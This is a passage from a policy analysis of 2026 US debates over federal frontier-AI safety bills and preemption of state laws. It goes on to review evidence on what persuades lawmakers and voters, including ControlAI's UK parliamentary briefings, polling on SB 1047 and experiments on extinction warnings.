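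A day earlier, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, had written to oppose the three-year freeze. They warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Companies could use the word "development" to challenge state laws. For example, a state law forbidding chatbots to encourage self-harm would apply to a finished product, but a company would comply partly by changing how it trains the model. Its lawyers could then argue that the state was regulating development.

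The sponsors then split up the draft, which would have had to go through as many as eight House committees as a single bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills containing most of the draft's contents cleared the Science Committee in July. By mid-September, none had reached the House floor. Splitting the draft meant each part could be blocked at fewer stages. But the safety rules were no longer in the same bill as training grants and research money, which might have attracted votes from members with little interest in frontier models.

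Trahan and Obernolte introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The table compares the four federal texts. The deadlines for the June draft come from Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

| Text | What developers would have to do | What states would lose |
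|---|---|---|
| White House framework, 20 March | Meet a "minimally burdensome national standard" | AI laws that the national standard overrides |
| Great American AI Act draft, 4 June | If revenue exceeds $500 million: publish a safety framework, undergo audits twice a year, report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Laws on how companies develop AI models, for three years |
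| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | All frontier developers: publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Large ones: also publish and follow a safety framework, with yearly audits. Very large ones: also accept continuous outside assessment | Power to impose new duties on developers in three areas (transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting), with no end date |
| Trahan's revision, 19 November | The FRONTIER Act's duties, with wider incident reporting, plus disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models | Only laws less protective than the federal one |

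The FRONTIER Act was stricter than any state law then in force. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), its penalties run up to $1 million per violation per day, while SB 53 allows $1 million per violation. The Act defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. Unlike SB 53, this would cover a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells little. The continuous assessments apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending.

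The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, although the secretary could renew it after a new finding. Anthropic asked for a similar power the same month. However, the secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, would have to be willing to use the power, and Howard Lutnick, who held the post in 2025, had supported the moratorium on state laws. The bill partly makes up for this by letting state attorneys general sue companies that break the federal transparency and audit rules, although states would give up writing some rules of their own.

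The narrower preemption clause won over at least one opponent. Public Knowledge, which had objected to the June draft, backed the new bill, according to a Trahan press release carried by Capitol Releases. ARI was still not persuaded and pointed out that the clause no longer had an expiry date.

ARI also objected that companies would still decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model. The bill treats a model as acceptably safe if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer that expects enormous benefits could justify a larger chance of disaster. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would instead have forbidden the release of a model whose risk was unreasonable. Under the summary's wording, the preemption clause might even let a state pass such a ban, since a ban is not a transparency, audit or reporting rule, though companies would surely challenge it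 in court.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor who called the bill "not perfect", wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face breach. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that he sought a committee vote in September. By mid-September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

### A ceiling or a floor

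On 19 November, sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would let states keep rules stricter than the federal ones. New York's RAISE Act, for example, gives companies 72 hours to report most serious incidents. The June draft would have replaced that deadline with 15 days. Under a federal floor of 15 days, New York could keep its 72 hours, but a state with a 30-day deadline would have to follow the federal rule.

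Many laws would be harder to compare. New York's deadline is short, but its main duties cover only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, while the FRONTIER Act covers some much smaller ones. Someone would have to decide whether "more protective" refers to the whole law or to each clause. If courts decide, companies could still use the federal law to delay state rules for years.

Companies also have a commercial reason to dislike a floor. A developer that sells one model in every state may find it cheapest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so California or New York could keep setting the national standard. A federal law that many advocates would consider a success could therefore leave the industry without the main thing it wanted.

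CCIA's case for a single rulebook rests partly on a November 2025 estimate by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that he attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much productivity rises when adoption speeds up. If state laws slow adoption half as much as Wagener assumes, and revenue changes in proportion, the savings fall by about $280 billion.

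Wagener's $600 billion estimate was also for preempting state AI laws in general. The FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules in only three areas and leave most laws on the use of AI in place. A hospital or bank deciding whether to adopt AI would still face those laws, so the estimate doesn't show how much this bill would save.

Schruers made a more concrete argument in a debate with Fiefia and Butler in Washington on 1 December, saying that some online-safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. This is closer to a real contradiction than anything supporters of the 2025 moratorium had offered Obsolete. But the FRONTIER Act as introduced would not resolve it, because the bill preserves state laws that protect minors. Schruers also said that preemption was not an objective "for its own sake" and that the question was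 whether the country had a harmonised approach.

Butler left some room for agreement. He wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct contradictions between state and federal law under ordinary constitutional rules. If the federal law were strong enough, states would have less reason to add to it, and companies would get something close to a single standard without a ban on state laws. But companies would have to accept the strict rules first and trust the states not to add more.

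Fiefia proposed leaving children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. This is close to the division in the original FRONTIER Act, but he objected to freezing state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from the June draft, and his objection applies even more strongly to the July bill, under which the states would have lost their authority permanently.

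### What the Democratic victory changed

From January, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor in both chambers. House Democrats chose Ted Lieu of California, who would reject a federal law that stops states from setting stricter rules, as chair of their caucus. He is drafting his own testing and disclosure bill, with minimum standards that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The industry's prospects without a federal deal have also worsened. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments, which makes new state laws more likely.

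Democrats still cannot pass a law alone. The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat supports the bill.

| Stage | Votes needed | Democrats from January | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

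The Senate's 60-vote threshold can stop even bills that pass the House almost unanimously. In September, the House voted 417–3 for a bill meant to make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats then blocked the bill, which had 57 supporters, three short of the threshold. Republicans will be able to do the same to a Democratic safety bill.

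Trahan may also lose the bill's main Republican, Jay Obernolte, over her revision. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that he had not signed on to the changes and that she might proceed without him. Obernolte had presented the July bill as a way "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)), and a federal floor would allow much of that patchwork to remain.

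A floor might attract different Republicans. Four Republican senators had turned against the 2025 moratorium before it collapsed, but they only had to vote against a federal ban. A libertarian such as Rand Paul could do that and still refuse to create a new federal regulator.

Trump's position is the larger obstacle. On 2 June, after backing off an earlier order in May, he signed an executive order that lets developers volunteer new models for government review. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. On 29 September, he and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

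The accord gives Trump an argument for vetoing a stricter law, since he can say the companies have already agreed to outside checks. It also weakens a common objection to such a law, because companies that accept auditors voluntarily can't easily claim that audits are unworkable. The accord does not override any state law, so the companies still need Congress to do that.

Some Republicans in Congress want more than voluntary promises. In July, Nathaniel Moran of Texas and Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order that the most powerful systems be slowed down or stopped. In November, Mike Lawler of New York and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer proposed compulsory government reviews before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to examine a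 model and could extend the review by another 30.

Moran also became a co-chair of the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which started on 19 November. The group will endorse bipartisan bills and arrange briefings after serious AI incidents, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026). Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*), and Moran brings the total to eight. Three of these Republicans represent Utah, where the White House had opposed Fiefia's bill.

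The caucus has no power to advance a bill, and its eight Republicans are far fewer than the 31 that Democrats might need to override a veto. Its members, including Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, also disagree about preemption. But the caucus lets Republicans support AI safety without first deciding whether a federal law should block stricter state laws.

Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that Obernolte wanted to settle the matter before the new Congress meets on 3 January. Democrats have less reason to hurry, because they will soon control the text. But waiting also hurts advocates, because the federal government gains no power to require audits or suspend a model in the meantime, and the Justice Department can go on suing states. The new majorities will also want to legislate on data centres, workers' welfare and civil rights, according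 to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and these subjects will compete with frontier safety for time.

At the debate on 1 December, Butler did not expect Trump to sign a bill within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one by then. Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. Fiefia will be a state senator when he reintroduces his bill in Utah. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, Utah could have kept the child protection plans in Fiefia's bill but not most of the bill's other duties. Under Trahan's revision, Utah could keep any parts of the bill that were stricter than the federal law.

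## What persuades lawmakers and voters in briefings, polls and experiments

Most of the legislators who will decide these bills are not AI specialists. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reviewed reports by AI committees in 18 US states and found that they emphasised benefits and covered risks only briefly. Advocates therefore have to explain the danger before they can win support for a remedy. Many have firm views on how to do this, based mostly on experience rather than controlled tests.

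### ControlAI's briefings in the British Parliament

ControlAI, the group that polled Europeans about liability during the fight over the AI Act, had no contacts in Parliament when it began briefing UK parliamentarians in late 2024. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) explains how she got the meetings. She first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, and writing to strangers worked better than she expected. She kept writing to people who did not answer, and at the end of meetings she tried to ask whether a colleague might be interested too.

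García Martínez offered a 45-minute briefing, usually with two of the group's staff. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so few offices had anyone free to study AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI.

She advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause human extinction, because a policy adviser at a campaign group lacks the authority to make it. She instead relied on trusted intermediaries, showing parliamentarians a 2023 statement in which scientists and AI executives called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. She let them read the signatories' names, which included Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and Bill Gates. If someone objected that executives exaggerate how powerful AI is to attract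 investors, she pointed to the scientists, and to employees who had risked their shares to speak out.

García Martínez also recommends arguments that a parliamentarian can repeat to constituents. One is that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that developers train a system on data rather than write its behaviour line by line, and do not fully understand the result. Another is that bridges, medicines and aircraft must pass safety checks before the public uses them. She brought newspaper articles and a YouGov poll in which 87% of respondents in the UK wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

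She then asked lawmakers to publicly sign a short statement that mentioned extinction and called for binding regulation. MPs and staffers who saw it early on told her nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But by May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she counts 140 first briefings by February 2026, 14 of them with staff only, and more than 100 supporters.

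lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, gives 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, from more than 160 meetings. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The post's writers belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare the conflict of interest. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reported more than 125 supporters on 30 July. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, gives a larger figure of 279 lawmakers briefed by March, but it includes other countries. For the UK alone, ControlAI says it has briefed over 150 parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office.

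### What a success rate of one in two leaves out

According to lgonza, about 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. The figure excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting. If all 160 meetings were with people who had not yet signed, about 78 signed afterwards, and the other 47 or so supporters were not persuaded by a briefing. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to constituents' emails. Others may have joined because colleagues had. García Martínez says recruitment became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters, who began to introduce her to others.

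The people she met had also chosen to meet her. A parliamentarian who gives 45 minutes to a stranger worried about AI is probably more open to the message than one who ignores the email. In a well-known 2006 model, political scientist Richard Hall and economist Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly supply information and labour to legislators who already agree with them. Some of ControlAI's briefings may have worked this way, by giving sympathetic people the facts and confidence to speak. That helps a campaign, but it doesn't mean the same briefing would convert half of the remaining members.

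We also don't know how many would have signed without a briefing. The success rate rose from a third to nearly a half in a year, perhaps because the pitch improved, because introductions brought in friendlier people, or because AI was in the news more. García Martínez herself says that sexualised deepfakes had made some parliamentarians doubt existing law.

ControlAI could tell these explanations apart by inviting a random half of the remaining parliamentarians now and the rest six months later. It would then compare signatures and speeches between the two halves, including people who refused a meeting. lgonza's percentages imply about 1,400 parliamentarians in total, so each half would have more than 600 people, enough to detect a rise in signatures from, say, 3% to 7%.

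lgonza also compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it recruited unusually fast for its size. About three of its staff worked on UK lawmakers, and they started with an unfamiliar issue. But the ranking depends on which lawmakers one counts. The table uses lgonza's totals for the three campaigns that are easiest to compare.

| Campaign | Duration | All lawmakers | MPs | MPs per year |
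|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 16 months | 125 | About 47 | About 35 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 5.5 years | 246 | 192 | About 35 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 12 months | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 3.5 years | 412 | 412 | About 118 |

Counting only MPs, ControlAI won supporters as quickly as Zero Hour but much more slowly than the People's Pledge and the Big Ask. Both of the faster campaigns had advantages ControlAI lacked, such as a sympathetic press for the People's Pledge and letters from about 200,000 people for the Big Ask. The Big Ask also asked less of MPs, since its 412 had signed a non-binding parliamentary motion.

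lgonza rates ControlAI's request as a demanding one, but this is debatable. The sentence about extinction only reports what scientists and executives have said. The statement does assert that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, but its policy request is that the government keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation", which a Labour MP can sign without defying the party. The early advisers were wrong that the word would frighten everyone off. They might have been right about a sentence in which the signatories predicted extinction themselves.

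A request to ban superintelligence is a harder test. ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Many parliamentarians would therefore go further than the original statement. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system able to cause serious damage to the UK's security, which might also cover a specialised hacking system that nobody would call superintelligent. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that the bill would make little progress beyond its second reading,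 scheduled for 13 November, because it lacked government support.

In Britain, ministers control most of Parliament's time, and signatures from backbenchers can embarrass a government with a secure majority but can't make it act. ControlAI had reached few ministers. Using official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while all non-industry groups combined had 28.

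### Two polls about the same bill

ControlAI showed parliamentarians a poll because many of them want to know what voters think. Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded, as both sides demonstrated during the debate over SB 1047 in 2024.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that the bill would create a state agency to decide how companies could develop AI. The Chamber also said that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying state bureaucrats, and that some people expected companies to move jobs out of California. After reading this, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The claim about start-ups was misleading because the bill's spending thresholds would have exempted nearly all of them.

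Supporters responded by agreeing on neutral wording with opponents. The poll using that wording found 62% in favour and 25% against, with strong support among both Democrats and Republicans. The bill's net support was plus 37 points in this poll and minus 18 in the other, a gap of 55 points. Some of that gap may come from differences in who answered and when. A pollster could isolate the effect of wording by putting each question to a random half of the same sample.

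The agreed version is the better guide to what Californians thought of the bill when they heard a fair description. The Chamber's version may still be useful to legislators, because it resembles the advertisements opponents would run. If support drops that far after three hostile sentences, it may not survive a well-funded campaign. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047 before the pollster described it, so few had a settled opinion.

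Broad support may also fail to move a legislator because so few people choose a candidate based on the issue. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters who divide as the agreed poll did, 62,000 would favour the bill and 25,000 would oppose it. If 1% of supporters and 4% of opponents would change their vote over the bill, a legislator who backs it gains 620 votes and loses 1,000. Donors and employers who would lose from the bill can make the difference larger.

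In 2026, voters seemed to care more about AI, although the evidence is mixed. AI still ranked low in Blue Rose Research's poll, but more than half of voters in NBC's November exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Lau and colleagues read this as an apparent mandate to address AI policy. If so, the mandate is vague, because voters who oppose data centres don't necessarily want Congress to audit frontier models.

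### Whether warnings about extinction distract from present harms

Digital-rights groups in Europe complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. If they were right, safety organisations would weaken potential allies whenever they alarmed the public about extinction.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They randomly assigned each person to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups would come from the headlines rather than from people's earlier opinions.

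The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, which remained their larger concern whatever they had read. A safety organisation can therefore warn the public about extinction without obviously harming a civil rights group's cause. The result also supports leading with present harms when campaigners want to reach as many people as possible, though people who worry about deepfakes won't necessarily support testing frontier models.

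However, the complaint was mainly about politicians and journalists, who have limited time, while the experiments measured what members of the public felt shortly after reading a few headlines. It is easier for a person to worry about two dangers at once than for a committee to find time for hearings on both. California has passed laws on both subjects, which suggests that the conflict is not severe there, but it is a single state.

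In an earlier experiment, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff (2023) worked with The Future Society, a nonprofit, to email more than 7,300 US state legislators about AI policy. Some legislators received a story and others received expert information, and the researchers tracked whether they clicked the links or registered for an online event. The stories drew about as much engagement as the expert information, which should discourage advocates from assuming that a technical subject needs a technical pitch. But clicking a link is a very small commitment, and the emails arrived before most state legislatures had a serious AI bill to debate.

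### Who brings evidence to regulators

Expert information has a more formal role once a law is in force. US federal agencies writing detailed rules usually have to publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and consider them before issuing the final version. Critics of the industry fear that companies will use this stage to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match, a problem scholars call information capture.

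*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined citations in comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The researchers removed duplicates, mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages, leaving 2,664 of the original 13,698. They used a language model to find every citation and checked its accuracy against documents they had labelled by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for length because longer comments contain more citations.

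The first column of figures in the table multiplies their estimate for business by their ratio for each group.

| Commenter | Citations in a comment of typical length | Research articles, compared with business | Legal sources, compared with business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times | 0.5 times |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.1 times | 3.3 times |
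| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times | 2.8 times |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 3.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Universities | 9.6 | About 8 times | 1.2 times |

Businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation, and what they cited was mostly websites. Their trade associations supplied more law and government material, which fits the division of labour seen in California, where companies stayed quiet while TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce objected to SB 53's text. (The differences from business in research for trade associations, and in law for universities and government bodies, are small or uncertain enough to be chance.)

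Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the theory of information capture. This is fair for citations, but a company can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and outsiders can't match that information. The researchers also left out reports attached to comments, which may have contained some technical evidence. And they did not measure whether any citation changed a rule, since many of the proposals had not led to a rule.

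The title of Tran and colleagues' paper comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke. In his terms, an "honest broker" widens a decision-maker's choices, while an "issue advocate" narrows them. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups honest brokers because the groups cited many kinds of source. But a group can do that even when every source favours its own proposal, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not record which options the comments endorsed.

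Of the 779 commenters checked for citing their own organisation's work, 38 accounted for 55% of such citations. These 38 included civil society groups, companies, universities and trade bodies, so an official who wants independent evidence should check each organisation's sources instead of trusting a whole category. About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter.

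Better evidence may still not change much. Tran and colleagues describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that when agencies referred to comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. They also cite work by Alexander Furnas and colleagues, which found that only 5% of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks were cited on both parties' sides. Advocates who want to persuade both parties may need to choose the studies they cite as carefully as their spokespeople.

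### When broad coalitions win

Advocates spend much of their effort recruiting unlikely allies, and general research on lobbying gives this strategy some support. In *When Diversity Works*, Wiebke Marie Junk (2019) studied lobbying coalitions on 50 policy issues in five Western European countries. She argued that a coalition of businesses and citizens' groups signals broad support to policymakers, but that its members must put in effort and make concessions to hold it together. She found that diversity helped on prominent issues, where many advocates were active, but not on obscure ones.

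If Junk's findings apply to AI in the United States, the alliance of unions, churches and populists was well suited to a public fight over a moratorium. It might add little to a negotiation over how a bill defines a safety incident, where a few like-minded lawyers could work faster. But Junk studied coalitions that groups had chosen to form, and groups may find it easier to recruit varied allies for proposals that were already likely to succeed. Her statistical controls can only partly account for this.

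The largest study of American lobbying suggests that coalitions seeking change usually lose. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues through Congress and federal agencies between 1999 and 2002. The issues came from the work of randomly selected lobbyists, so the sample was not limited to well-known disputes. After four years, policy had not changed on about six in ten issues. When policy did change, it often changed a lot. The side with more money did not reliably win, partly because wealthy and poor groups were often on the same side.

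That finding should not reassure advocates much. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy already reflects the advantages that powerful groups won in the past, so a wealthy industry can benefit just by preserving it. But in AI, the status quo also helps advocates, because it includes the state laws that Congress has not overridden.

The high failure rate also makes it hard to learn from single campaigns. Suppose a good choice of messenger raises a bill's chance of passing from 10% to 15%. That is a large improvement, but the bill still has an 85% chance of failing, and if it fails, its supporters may wrongly decide that the messenger was a mistake.

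### Which beliefs about messengers have been tested

Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor the Schiffs varied who delivered the message, so their experiments can't settle most arguments about spokespeople. The table lists some common beliefs among advocates and the best evidence for each.

| Belief | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Famous scientists and AI executives can deliver an extinction warning better than a campaigner can | ControlAI's experience, without a comparison |
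| Politicians will not sign a statement that mentions extinction | Contradicted in Britain, where the statement attributed the warning to others |
| Legislators respond better to experts than to stories | Tested by the Schiffs, who found little difference |
| Republicans listen to Republicans | Tested on other issues, as described below |
| Bereaved parents are the strongest witnesses for chatbot rules | Experience in California and Congress, without a comparison |
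| An unlikely alliance impresses policymakers | Junk's observations in Europe, for prominent issues |

To test party loyalty, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) told randomly chosen Republicans that Donald Trump supported a particular policy. Many moved towards that position, whether it was liberal or conservative. This makes it plausible that White House opposition could turn Republican voters against a safety bill, or that Trump's approval could win them over. The study gives weaker support for using a former Republican campaign manager or a state legislator as a messenger, because few voters are loyal to either.

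Practitioners also disagree about whether to change the message for each audience. Brendan Steinhauser's group worded its ads differently for different political audiences. García Martínez gave every party the same argument, partly because parliamentarians would stop trusting her if they found out she had told their opponents something else. She noticed few differences between parties, and thought a lawmaker's background in computer science or environmental policy mattered more. Both approaches could be right, since members of Parliament talk to one another and viewers of different television channels mostly don't. Researchers could easily test this on voters by randomly assigning them to see either the shared message or a tailored one.

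Experiments on messengers would have to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 60% to 65% when a bill carries a different endorser's name, a researcher needs about 1,470 people for each endorser. Detecting an effect that is five points larger on Republicans than on Democrats takes about four times as many people, or nearly 12,000 to compare two endorsers. That is more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments combined, but the study would cost far less than the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores.
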